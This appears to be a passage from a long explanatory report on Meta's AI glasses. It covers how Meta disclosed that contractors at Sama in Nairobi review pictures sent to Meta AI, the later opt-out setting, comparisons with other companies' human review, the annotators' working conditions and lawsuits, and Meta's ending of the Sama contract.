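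### Private Processing

In September 2026 Meta announced a different kind of protection for the glasses, called Private Processing, which aims to let Meta's servers work on people's data without Meta being able to read it. Meta had first developed it for AI features in WhatsApp. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the design.

It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the company running the machine cannot read. Before sending anything, the glasses obtain an anonymous token, which shows that the request is legitimate without tying it directly to the wearer's account. Another company's relay passes the traffic to a gateway, which picks a protected environment to handle it.

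The glasses then check that environment's hardware credentials and software against a public ledger, where Meta must record every version of the software it uses for this purpose. Nobody can secretly delete an entry, so outside researchers can notice if Meta introduces a version that leaks data. The glasses connect only if the check succeeds. They then send encrypted data, which an AI model processes inside the protected environment.

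Some features need to remember things, such as an earlier conversation. Before this information leaves the protected environment, the system encrypts it with a key that the user provides. Meta stores the encrypted copy, but nothing can read it until the user's device supplies the key again.

For data that takes this route, the design would rule out ordinary human review. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), only the user's device and the chosen protected environments can decrypt a request in the WhatsApp version. Meta could not pass a picture to a contractor if it could not open the picture itself. Pogorelec notes that the protections also limit how Meta's engineers can diagnose faults.

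It is much less clear whether this applies to the pictures that annotators were seeing. Pogorelec mentions streaming transcription, contextual search and long-term recall as tasks the system should handle. A question about a plant on the windowsill is a different task, and Meta could keep processing it in the old way. Meta also has a reason to, because it uses such questions to improve Meta AI and couldn't do that if it could no longer read them. A company could protect wearers' privacy and still collect material for improving its AI by asking them to donate particular pictures for review, which would at least make the sharing deliberate.

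It is also unclear how much of Private Processing has reached people's glasses. Pogorelec writes that Meta "is expanding" it to them, which could mean that some features are already in use or that the work is still under way. The announcement alone is not good evidence that human review has ended.

The protection depends on the security of the hardware and software behind it. Auditors found a flaw in the WhatsApp version that could have exposed users' messages, and Meta fixed it, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is sceptical of the approach for messaging. Its article *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), published five days before Meta's announcement, contrasts the approach with end-to-end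 encryption, in which only the people in a conversation can read the messages.

Even so, a flaw that a skilled attacker might exploit is a much smaller risk than a system that routinely shows pictures to contractors. If Meta sent every picture from the glasses through Private Processing, face blurring would matter far less, because no annotator would see the pictures. This would not protect the pictures that Sama's staff had already seen.

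## What Meta told buyers about human review

Before the Swedish newspapers published, a buyer who read enough of Meta's legal documents could have learned that people may review what wearers send to Meta AI. The advertising was more reassuring, and staff in some shops got the facts wrong. The data choice wearers made during setup didn't cover the pictures annotators saw.

### Advertising and shops

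Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes a similar line, "built with your privacy in mind". Neither line mentions human review, but a buyer could reasonably take "controlled by you" to mean that the wearer decides who sees the pictures. Wearers do largely control who sees their ordinary photos and videos, which by default stay on the glasses and the phone. But they did not have that control over pictures sent to Meta AI, at least in the United States, where no setting let them ask about what they were looking at and also block human review. A class action in California alleges that the slogans were false advertising.

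The Swedish reporters visited ten retailers and asked what happened to the data. Staff assured them that nothing was shared, and many believed that everything stayed in the app. This was roughly right for someone who only wanted to take photos, but wrong for anyone who planned to use the assistant. Ten shops are too few to show how common the mistake was across Europe, but they do show that a customer who asked directly before paying could get a false answer. The staff may well have believed what they said, since it resembles Meta's own account of how it handles ordinary photos.

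A staff guide from Sunglass Hut, a chain owned by EssilorLuxottica, gives more accurate answers and appears to date from 2026. If a customer asks whether anyone reviews private moments, the guide tells staff to answer that contractors sometimes review what users share with Meta AI, after steps to filter it. It also advises staff to acknowledge concerns honestly, "shifting the focus to photo privacy and the bystander LED" (the capture light) as the customer becomes more confident. Both subjects mainly concern ordinary photos and videos, where Meta's privacy protections are strongest, so a customer might not hear about the reviewers without asking specifically.

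### The set-up choice and the network test

The reporters then bought a pair of glasses, declined to share extra data during set-up and tried the assistant. When they examined the network traffic, they found that data was still going to Meta's servers.

Someone who monitors a phone's traffic can see which computers it contacts, when, and roughly how much data it sends. The data is normally encrypted, so they can't usually see whether it contains a picture, a voice recording or a battery reading. Some of the traffic would have occurred anyway, because Meta automatically collects what it calls Essential Data, such as battery status, Bluetooth connections and error reports. But the assistant needed Meta's servers to answer, and Meta states in its policy that it processes pictures when someone asks about them. The shop staff were therefore wrong to say that nothing left the app.

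The evidence for human review comes from the annotators and from Meta's later confirmation that it uses contractors. The test did not show that anyone looked at the reporters' pictures, because a company can process a picture on its servers, return an answer and delete it without a person opening it.

The reporters declined to share extra data, but this did not change what happened to the pictures, because what they declined was almost certainly Additional Data, which does not include photos and videos. A wearer who had only refused to share usage statistics could easily think they had refused to share pictures.

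Meta handled cloud media, the optional online storage for ordinary photos, more carefully. The first time a wearer turns it on, Meta shows extra information and asks them to confirm. The assistant's access to the camera was on by default, so Meta did not ask for a separate decision about sending the pictures that contractors could see.

### Where the documents mention human review

The main legal document for the glasses is the Supplemental Meta Platforms Technologies Privacy Policy, whose title doesn't mention glasses. Sunglass Hut's guide suggests searching online for "AI Glasses Privacy Policy" to find it.

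The US version of the policy in force when the Swedish report appeared had taken effect on 21 October 2025. It begins with Meta accounts and virtual reality headsets, so a buyer must scroll a long way to reach the part on wearable products. There, Meta states that it may use pictures and voice recordings from the assistant to improve its products. Further down, Meta mentions "trained reviewers", but only in connection with voice. Meta does not directly state in the part on wearables that a person may look at a picture. The words "human review" appear in the part about headsets, also in connection with voice.

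The statement that covers pictures is in a separate document, Meta's terms for its AI services, which the buyer has to follow a link to read. The link is in a sentence about sharing prompts and photos with third parties, so the buyer has little reason to expect it to lead to a clause about reviewers. In those terms, Meta reserves the right to review people's interactions with its AIs and says the review "can be automated or manual (human)".

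To reach the clause, a buyer therefore has to go from the advertisement or the box to the supplemental policy, find its part on wearables, then go to the AI terms and find the clause there. The buyer then has to work out how it applies to the glasses, because it covers all of Meta's AI services and refers to conversations and messages, which sounds more like a chat on a phone than a view of someone's bathroom.

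Meta's explanations of voice review are easier to follow, but the examples, such as checking that the glasses skipped to the next song, are mild. *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses*, a Meta help page for British users, describes a reviewer checking whether the glasses took a photo. These examples are believable, but they would not lead anyone to expect a stranger to see them undressed.

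Gizmodo accuses Meta of burying something undesirable in its terms to protect itself legally, hoping nobody would notice. The clause's position supports the claim that it was buried, but doesn't show what Meta hoped. Technology companies commonly put important details several links down in long policies. European law has its own test of whether a disclosure is clear enough.

### Whether wearers could refuse

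News reports differed on whether wearers had a choice. Fortune said the footage came from users who "opt into data sharing" for AI training, but The Decoder reported that users could not turn the processing off.

For American wearers in February 2026, The Decoder was much closer to the truth than Fortune. The only opt-in that matches Fortune's description covers Additional Data, which excludes pictures. However, The Decoder's statement is about processing, not human review. Meta has to process a picture to answer a question about it, but it doesn't have to show the picture to a contractor afterwards. At that time, American wearers couldn't allow processing and refuse review. They could avoid both by switching off "Hey Meta", which meant giving up one of the main reasons to buy the glasses.

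Wearers once had more choice about how Meta used their voice recordings. PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice recorded* reported that Meta would train its AI on voice commands unless the wearer opted out, and on any picture the wearer asked Meta AI to analyse. Meta was therefore already using pictures from the assistant before it changed its rules in April 2025.

Meta announced that change in an email to owners on 29 April 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025). The option to stop Meta storing their voice recordings was "no longer available", as MacRumors quotes the email. Meta also told owners, "You're still in control", because they could turn off "Hey Meta" or delete their interactions at any time. Meta promises to stop using deleted recordings to improve its products, but deletion is a weaker protection than refusing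 storage, because a reviewer may hear a recording before the wearer deletes it.

The rules also depend on where the wearer lives. The table compares four regional versions of the supplemental policy. The European Economic Area is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

| Region and date the text took effect | Pictures and video sent to Meta AI | Voice recordings |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 21 October 2025 | Meta may use them to improve its products | Stored by default |
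| European Economic Area, 5 March 2026 | Not on the list of uses for product improvement | Stored for improvement only if the wearer agrees |
| Canada, 29 June 2026 | Meta may use them to improve its products | Stored by default |
| United Kingdom, 12 October 2026 | Meta may use them to improve its products | Stored for improvement only if the wearer agrees |

Under the Canadian text, which took effect four months after the Swedish report, Meta still stores voice recordings by default and lets trained reviewers work on them. In the British text, Meta gives wearers a choice about their voice recordings but not about the transcripts, which it uses to improve its products either way. It justifies this by its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require consent. The European and British texts show that the assistant works without stored recordings, so Meta had no technical need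 to remove the choice in the United States.

The European text is the hardest to interpret. It does not list pictures from the assistant among the things Meta uses to improve its products. But Meta's general privacy policy, which sets out its own purposes for using data, also applies to the glasses, so the omission does not guarantee that nobody in Nairobi would see a picture taken in Stockholm.

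It is also uncertain when Meta started using Europeans' exchanges with the assistant. Sunglass Hut's guide gives 27 May 2026, but the year should probably be 2025. Meta began training its AI on Europeans' public posts and AI interactions on 27 May 2025, and the guide refers to notifications like those Meta announced that April in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). If the year is wrong, Meta was already using some AI interactions from the EU when the Swedish report appeared, though perhaps not pictures from the glasses.

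In the same announcement, Meta promised Europeans a form for objecting to this use of their data at any time, an option Americans lacked. But the form concerns training, so an objection wouldn't necessarily stop a reviewer from checking whether the assistant had answered a question correctly.

Meta is also clearer about how long it keeps voice recordings than about how long it keeps pictures. Voice recordings have a one-year limit, but the regional policies for the glasses set no limit for pictures sent to the assistant. In a separate disclosure, Meta (2025) states that it keeps "Product Data" from the glasses for as long as it needs to, decided case by case. That rule may not apply to pictures, because the formats the disclosure lists for this data include audio and text files but no image files.

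### Meta's answers since the report

Meta first replied to the reporters after two months, in an email that referred them to its terms and privacy policy. Once the story had spread, the company defended human review. It said that photos and videos stay on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares them. A spokesperson told Engadget that when people share content with Meta AI, contractors sometimes review it to improve the service, "as many other companies do". According to WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds*, Meta also said that it filters the material first and that the review is "stated in our privacy policy".

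Meta is right that ordinary photos stay with the wearer by default. Its claim about disclosing human review is weaker. Its documents together cover human review of pictures, but the clearest statement is in the AI terms rather than the policy written for the glasses.

Much of the defence depends on Meta's broad use of the word "share", which covers pictures the wearer never saw or chose. Meta could have avoided much of the confusion by telling buyers that when they ask the assistant about something they see, it takes a picture that a contractor may look at.

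Meta's answers hardly changed for some months. According to Gizmodo, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, did not address the revelations in a question-and-answer video in mid-March, weeks after the newspapers published them. On 27 March, Meta added a clarification to its 2025 announcement about Europeans, saying that it may train its AI on private messages if people choose to share them with its AI features. This rule concerns messaging, not the glasses, but it has a similar consequence for other people. "Someone in the chat" can share the messages, so one person can hand over what another wrote, just as a wearer who asks a question can hand over a picture of whoever else is in the room.

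In July 2026, Meta published answers to common questions about the glasses. The answers emphasized the capture light, which Meta said shows that the glasses are capturing content "for your gallery". This wording is accurate but narrow, because pictures taken for the assistant don't go into the gallery. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported Meta's position on human review in much the same terms as in March.

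The most important change came in late September 2026, when Meta introduced a setting called "Store visual data from AI experiences". The News International reported in *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026) that if a wearer turns it off, people can't view the pictures and video the assistant takes from then on, and Meta doesn't store them or use them for training. The setting covers both single questions and Live AI. Bell (2026) also reported, in *How to stop Meta training its AI models*, that the setting controls whether workers can review the material.

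So The Decoder's statement that users can't refuse is now out of date for pictures. However, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, 2026) describes the protection as an opt-out, so wearers have to act to get it. The News International reports that they can make the choice during set-up or when the app notifies them. To change it later, they open the glasses' settings in the app and choose "Meta AI" under "Experiences", according to *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026).

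Turning the setting off does not affect pictures Meta has already processed, voice recordings, anything people share with Meta AI through Messenger or Instagram, or metadata about pictures. The metadata can include an AI-written description of a picture, so Meta might keep no image of someone getting dressed in a bedroom but still have a sentence describing the scene. A description is much less intrusive than the picture, though many people would not want Meta to keep that either.

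Users who opt out appear to lose little. The News International reports that visual reminders are the only feature Meta says might be less available. If the assistant can answer nearly every question without storing the picture, Meta could presumably have offered this choice when it first put the assistant on the glasses. It would have lost training material, and it may lose a good deal now if many people opt out.

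Also, only the wearer can turn off the setting, and a partner who walks into the room may not know whether the wearer has done so.

### Amazon, Apple and Google

Meta is correct that other companies have people review what customers send to an assistant. Over about four months in 2019, journalists revealed the practice at Amazon, Apple and Google. Those cases involved voice recordings, and all three companies soon gave customers more control over the recordings than Meta's American customers had over their pictures before September 2026.

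Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that Amazon had thousands of people around the world listening to recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant, to improve it. By August, Amazon had added a setting that let customers exclude their recordings from human review.

In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported that contractors were listening to Google Assistant recordings, after hearing more than a thousand of them itself. Google suspended the review in the EU and later said it would include people's audio only if they confirmed they wanted to take part.

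The Guardian's report on Apple's Siri followed later that month. Apple suspended its review, apologised and made participation opt-in from that autumn. It also said only its own employees would listen to the recordings, which ruled out an arrangement like Meta's with Sama.

In August 2019 Bloomberg reported that Facebook, as Meta was then called, had paid contractors to transcribe voice chats from its Messenger app. Facebook replied that, like Apple and Google, it had paused the work. The company had therefore seen how people reacted when they learned about human review from the press more than six years before the report on the glasses.

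Apple still had its opt-in at the end of 2025, but in March of that year Amazon withdrew an option on some Echo speakers to process requests without sending recordings to its servers. EMARKETER's *Ray-Ban Smart Glasses users lose opt-out as Meta prioritizes AI training* likens Meta's April 2025 change to Amazon's approach. The comparison is fair for sending recordings to the cloud, but Echo owners could still tell Amazon not to save them, while Meta's American customers could only delete theirs afterwards.

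Meta compares most favorably with Google's newer assistant, Gemini. Human reviewers, including contractors, see a sample of adults' conversations with Gemini unless the user turns off the setting that saves their activity. However, Gemini's privacy page warns people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The nearest equivalent to Meta's Live AI is Gemini Live, whose recordings can include video from the phone's camera. In 2025 Google made the use of those recordings a separate choice that is off by default.

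Voice assistants are an imperfect comparison because a recording of someone asking for the weather usually reveals less than a picture of their bedroom. Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, is a closer comparison. The Intercept reported in January 2019 that Ring had given staff in Ukraine access to customers' videos, which workers labelled to train its software to recognise objects. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch private videos without customers' consent. One employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women, some filmed in bedrooms and bathrooms.

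Ring's terms gave it the right to use recordings for "product improvement and development", but the commission argued that the company had buried this and never properly obtained consent for human review. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the videos it had reviewed unlawfully and any algorithms derived from them. Amazon denied breaking the law, and the case was settled, so no court decided whether a clause in the terms would have been enough to obtain consent.

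## Working conditions at Sama in Nairobi

The annotators had signed agreements not to talk about the work, and wearers had little chance of learning who reviewed their pictures. The annotators told the Swedish newspapers that they worked night shifts and ten-hour shifts in an office with cameras and a ban on phones. They believed anyone who asked questions would lose their job.

Other Sama workers have described the company in similar terms. But most of the detailed evidence on pay, contracts and counselling covers Sama's annotation work in general. Some of the best-known allegations concern moderating Facebook posts, a different job that Sama stopped doing in March 2023.

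### The glasses project

A Kenyan lawsuit by 30 former Sama workers against Meta and Sama adds some detail about the glasses work (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One of the workers, known in court as MAE, says he reviewed, transcribed and labelled images, video and audio. He alleges that everything on his screen on the first day was sexual, which was not in his job description. He says that when he tried to protest, he was given a non-disclosure agreement to sign.

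MAE says things got worse when a project for Meta's glasses called "live AI" arrived. If he has the name right, his account is the most direct evidence so far that annotators saw footage from Live AI. He also says the workers saw bombings, gunfights and strangling, which go well beyond the scenes reported in February.

These are allegations, and some of the details are inconsistent. Thirty workers claiming 100 million shillings each would be seeking 3 billion in total, not 3.6 billion. Another worker, DHM, says shifts grew from eight hours to nine in June 2026, but MAE says Sama had dismissed him by 30 April.

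Work schedules filed with the case support DHM's account of the length of the shifts, but not the date. One schedule lists seven hours of work, a 46-minute break and 28 minutes for well-being. From 14 January 2026, the work rose to eight hours and 26 minutes and the break fell to 30 minutes. If the breaks came on top of the work, the whole shift went from about eight and a quarter hours to just under nine. The annotators who mentioned ten-hour shifts may have had a different schedule or been counting overtime.

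### Pay, contracts and targets

No published pay figure covers the glasses work. The best evidence on Sama's annotators comes from Fairwork (2025), a research project run from Oxford and Berlin that scores companies on how they treat workers. Fairwork interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers in Kenya and Uganda and reviewed evidence from management. It found the workers through unions, labour groups and a public call, which may have attracted people with complaints. Sama took part but did not let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its staff, either of which could have corrected for that.

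In August 2025, Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month. That is roughly $1.30 an hour for someone working eight and a half hours a day, five days a week. In an interview that Green Social Thought republished, Michael Geoffrey Asia remembered earning about $240 a month at Sama, where he described videos and drew boxes around faces for various Meta projects.

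Fairwork found that Sama paid reliably and above the legal minimum. The dispute is over whether it pays a living wage, enough for a worker and their dependents to live decently. Sama said in April 2026 that its teams receive "living wages and full benefits", according to Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*. But Fairwork points out that Sama's calculation leaves out food for dependents, typically the largest expense for a poor household. A salary can therefore meet Sama's standard and still be too low for an annotator with children. One worker told Fairwork that he had to borrow money to cover his needs.

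Other pay figures often quoted for Sama belong to different projects. Sama's *Ethical AI* page states that it paid three times the minimum wage and twice the living wage, but this refers to content moderators. CBS News found that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker for work on OpenAI's systems, while the workers got about $2. Sama called the $2 a fair wage for the region. Some of the difference would have gone to offices, managers and equipment rather than profit. The amount Meta paid Sama for the glasses work is not public.

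New annotators start on a training contract of up to ten days and then move to a fixed-term contract tied to a client's project. In 2023, Sama promised to make one-year contracts the default, but two years later it had not. One image annotator told Fairwork that Sama renewed her contract every six months, with no guarantee of the next renewal. As of October 2025, Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years of service.

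Between contracts, workers may be "on the bench", waiting unpaid in the hope that Sama will rehire them. The practice is not unique to Sama. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator for a US-based outsourcing firm in Nairobi describes months on the bench and trouble paying for rent and food.

Sama's fixed-term contracts help to explain why annotators thought it was dangerous to ask questions. Instead of dismissing a worker it found difficult, Sama could let the contract expire without paying severance. Workers told Fairwork that they didn't raise problems because they feared their contracts wouldn't be renewed. There is no publicly documented case of Sama punishing anyone for asking about the glasses footage.

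Annotators have daily targets and can receive a formal warning for missing them. Sama now sets the targets automatically from each team's average performance, which it says keeps them in line with normal working hours. These targets can still be hard to meet for anyone who works slowly, including someone who needs a few minutes to recover from an upsetting clip. Some workers told Fairwork that they had corrected tasks and attended wellness sessions outside paid hours. Sama then changed its overtime policy so that this time counts as work.

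In 2025 Fairwork gave Sama three points out of ten, down from five in 2023. The drop does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse, because Fairwork gave credit for promises in 2023 but wanted evidence in 2025 that Sama had kept them. It could not confirm seven of the 24 promises. It also recorded 22 new changes or commitments and found that some conditions had improved.

*The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) had already reported low wages, insecure work and tight discipline, based on fieldwork at Sama's East African centres. Mark Graham worked on both studies, so they are not entirely independent.

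### Why the secrecy rules cut both ways

A company handling such footage has good reason to ban phones and watch the room, because an annotator with a phone could quickly photograph a naked stranger on the screen and send the picture to anyone. The rules seem to have worked, at least against the press, since the Swedish reporters never obtained any footage.

Sama stopped using screen-monitoring software in 2023, but one worker told Fairwork that the company even controlled visits to the toilet. "You feel like you are always being watched," he said. He was speaking about Sama in general, not about the glasses project, where security may have been tighter.

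The confidentiality agreements cover much more than copying footage. According to Muthoni, the agreement in the new lawsuit forbade workers to disclose any information, even after the agreement ended, and a separate exit form bound them to silence for five years. On 5 March 2026, six days after the Swedish report, a Sama manager told staff not to answer journalists' questions about the company or its clients, but to notify their own manager and forward the request to Sama's press address.

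Unlike the people in the footage, Sama's annotators could see that the filter missed some faces and that some people seemed unaware of the camera. A worker could have reported this to a data protection authority without identifying anyone, but would have risked breaking the confidentiality agreement.

The problem would be more serious if annotators came across evidence of a crime. MAE alleges that the material he sorted for Meta included sexual and violent content involving children aged 13 to 18. A court might well refuse to enforce an agreement that stopped someone from reporting child abuse to the police, but a worker on a six-month contract may not know that, or may not want to test it in court.

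Secrecy can also make it harder to get help. A worker who takes the agreement literally cannot tell a spouse or an outside doctor what is causing the nightmares. Workers can presumably tell Sama's counsellors, but the counsellors work for the company, and workers who worry about getting another contract may not speak freely. There is no public evidence that Sama has ever pursued a worker for talking to a doctor.

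Sama has internal channels for complaints and whistleblowing. It promised Fairwork that workers' complaints would not affect their contract renewals, but it was too early for Fairwork to judge the results.

The workers in the new case want the court to declare the non-disclosure agreement void. A narrower agreement would be better. It could forbid workers to copy footage or identify the people in it, but expressly let them speak to regulators, the police, lawyers, doctors and unions. That would protect the woman in the bedside-table clip at least as well as total silence does, and it would give an annotator a way to act on her behalf.

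### Facebook moderation and the Kenyan courts

Before the glasses project, Sama moderated Facebook content for Meta, deciding whether posts broke the platform's rules. The material included beheadings and child abuse. MediaWell reports that Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, lost his job in 2019 after organising more than 100 colleagues, and that pay was as low as $1.50 an hour.

Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi in May 2022. He alleged that misleading job advertisements had drawn people into the work without warning them what it involved. He said this amounted to forced labour and, for some workers brought in from elsewhere, human trafficking. He also accused the companies of union busting and of giving moderators too little mental health support. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

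In January 2023, Sama told its staff that it would stop content moderation, which it says had made up less than 4% of its business, and concentrate on labelling. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that more than 200 people stood to lose their jobs, but that Meta kept about 1,500 Sama staff on data labelling. Sama therefore continued to work for Meta after moderation ended, and this relationship later brought glasses footage to Nairobi.

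In March 2023, 183 moderators brought a second case. They claimed that their dismissal was unfair and that Meta had told its next moderation contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

Meta argued in both cases that it had never employed the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because its companies are in the United States and Ireland. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, writes that Justice Jacob Gakeri refused in February 2023 to remove Meta from Motaung's case, after Motaung's lawyers argued that the company earned advertising revenue in Kenya. In the other case, a judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's software. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in both cases.

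These rulings let the workers pursue their case against Meta in Kenya, but they did not decide whether Meta had mistreated anyone. Mediation failed in 2023, although Sama said it had reached separate agreements with about 60 moderators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That December a judge declined to hold Meta in contempt of court and said the case would get priority if the parties could not settle it, DW reported.

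More than two years later, the moderators were still waiting for rulings. Justice Nduma Nderi had been due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Both cases were still open in late March, and there has been no sign of a final judgment since. In November, The Oversight Lab, a rights group, was still calling for compensation for the workers, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

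A third case against Meta in Kenya concerns hate speech on Facebook during the war in Ethiopia, not working conditions. The High Court decided in April 2025 that it could hear this case too, and the parties were due back in court on 12 November 2026 (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

The glasses annotators should now find it easier than Motaung did to bring Meta before a Kenyan court, but they may have more trouble showing that Meta was their employer. Sama has its own annotation platform, SamaHub, and if the annotators used that instead of Meta's software, they would lose one of the arguments that helped the moderators.

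A bill introduced in Kenya's parliament in 2024 could limit outsourcing companies' liability for labour and human rights violations, according to Fairwork. Thirty-five tech workers went to court to stop it. They say Kenya's president announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports.

### Evidence of psychological harm

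The most detailed medical evidence about people who did this kind of work at Sama comes from the moderators' case. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist, examined 140 of the former moderators about a year after they stopped working. Many still had signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and major depression, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reports that the moderators described insomnia, panic attacks, flashbacks and nightmares about particular posts in their petition. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines, and some had lost their sex drive or seen their marriages break down, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*.

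Kanyanya examined people who were suing for compensation, so his results can't show how common such illness is among moderators generally. The moderators he examined had also lost their jobs, and some were migrants who risked having to leave Kenya. Those pressures could have caused some of the depression, but they are a much less likely cause of flashbacks to particular posts.

These findings do not apply directly to annotators who see a stranger undress, because the standard American definition of PTSD requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Watching such material at work can count as exposure, but watching an adult shower would not, however uncomfortable it made the annotator. The research on moderators becomes much more relevant if MAE is right that the glasses footage included shootings and strangling, but his is so far the only public account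 of such scenes.

Intimate footage could still harm annotators in other ways. Those who believe that the people on screen don't know about the camera may feel complicit in something wrong, but they have to keep working to be paid. Religious or family expectations about nudity could add to the shame for some. Repeated exposure to sexual material might also affect annotators' relationships.

Asia's experience after or alongside his work at Sama is the closest evidence available. In 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*, he describes labelling pornography for eight hours a day for a data company. He developed insomnia and PTSD and became unable to have sex with his wife.

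Asia's case shows that material without graphic violence may be harmful too, but it is only one case, and his work was more extreme in some respects. He watched pornography all day, while the annotators on the glasses project described a mixture that included ordinary living rooms. He also had a second job exchanging sexual messages with strangers under a false identity, which could have caused some of the damage. But people in commercial pornography usually know they are being filmed, so Asia may have been spared one of the things that troubled the glasses annotators most.

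No published study appears to have measured how intimate footage from smart glasses affects the people who label it. A useful study would compare annotators on the glasses project with colleagues who label other material, such as traffic scenes, for the same pay and under the same targets. Otherwise it would be hard to separate the effect of the footage from the effect of the rest of the job.

Sama's website lists counsellors, psychological support and regular wellness breaks, and in April 2026 the company said that licensed practitioners offered counselling on site. Inspiring Workplaces, which gave Sama a well-being award in 2025, reports a team of ten psychologists, a figure from the company's own submission. If the team served all of Sama's workers in Kenya (more than 3,000) and Uganda (about 300), there would be roughly one psychologist for every 330 people. A team of that size could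 help workers who came forward but could hardly see everyone regularly.

MAE says he and his colleagues had no support. But the schedule his own side filed includes 28 minutes for well-being, which suggests that Sama set some time aside. It is unclear whether the annotators could use those minutes when they needed them, or whether Sama kept them after shifts became longer in January.

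## The end of Meta's contract with Sama

Within seven weeks of the Swedish newspapers' reports, Meta ended a major contract with Sama, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi. Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards. Sama denied this, and a Kenyan labour organiser accused Meta of retaliating against workers who had spoken out. By November, Sama was going out of business.

### From the Swedish report to the redundancies

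Meta paused its work with Sama at some point after the report of 27 February 2026 while it looked into the workers' concerns, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*. Neither company has said when the pause began or which projects it covered, but it probably did not cover all of them. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a Sama worker, whom it calls Grace, who was still working from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in April while a Meta system tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks.

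Meta then gave Sama formal notice that it was ending what Sama called a "major engagement at its Nairobi office" (Associated Press, 2026). The date of that notice is not public, but it must have come before 16 April, because Sama had already tried to keep the contract by then. In a press release that day, 48 days after the Swedish report, Sama said those efforts had failed and that it had issued a "formal notice of intended redundancy" (quoted by Owuor, 2026, in *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Nairobi workers after Meta ends contract*). On 30 April the BBC reported the end of the contract and the dispute over the reasons for it, and much of the world's press followed.

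The figure of 1,108 comes from Sama's release. TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi* quotes the release as saying the process would affect 1,108 "current employees, a significant number of whom" worked on the project Meta had ended, so some of them did other work. Sama gave the number before anyone had left, and nobody seems to have published a final count.

It is also unclear how many of them had worked on the glasses. Tech-ish pointed out that neither company had said whether the project that was ending was the glasses work. At least some of the glasses annotators probably lost their jobs. The worker known in court as MAE, who describes a "live AI" project for the glasses, says Sama had dismissed him by 30 April. But WeeTracker's headline, *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026), goes too far, because nobody has established how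 many of the employees who spoke to the reporters were among the 1,108.

### Why Meta ended the contract

Meta said it ended the contract because Sama "don't meet our standards". It would not say which standards Sama had missed or when it had decided this, according to The Next Web.

Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed". Analytics Insight's *Meta Drops Kenyan Firm Sama Following Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Scandal* quotes a statement in which Sama said that "at no point were we notified of any failure". Stuff reports that Sama also told the BBC it had "consistently met" operational, security and quality standards. This response was much sharper than the one two weeks earlier, when its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, said only that "client programs evolve". Sama may have been hoping to part on good terms until Meta blamed it in public.

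Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against the workers who had talked. He said the standards Meta was enforcing were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to that allegation.

Meta and Wambalo could be describing the same decision. Contracts for this kind of work normally require confidentiality, and Sama's staff had talked to reporters. If confidentiality was the standard Meta had in mind, they disagree about whether a company should drop a contractor because its workers revealed something customers had good reason to know. Meta may also have found careless labelling or weak security. It would be harder for Meta to blame Sama for the faces and naked bodies on the annotators' screens, because Meta says it filters the material before contractors see it.

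HapaKenya (2026) reported speculation that Meta's motive was instead a "strategic retreat" from Kenya. The country's data protection regulator had confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating the glasses, and Kenyan courts had ruled that former Facebook moderators could sue Meta there. Alternatively, Meta may simply have wanted cheaper annotation or less of it.

Each explanation would have left different evidence. If Sama's work was poor, there should be audits, quality scores or warning letters, some of them from before the reporters first contacted Meta. Sama denied receiving any warning, which was risky because Meta could embarrass it by producing one. If Meta mainly wanted silence, its internal messages should be mostly about the leak, and its next contractor should be working under stricter secrecy rules. If Meta wanted to avoid Kenya's courts, it would send the work abroad rather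 than to another firm in Nairobi. If Meta was cutting costs, the plan would probably have existed before the reporters got in touch, and might have affected other contractors too.

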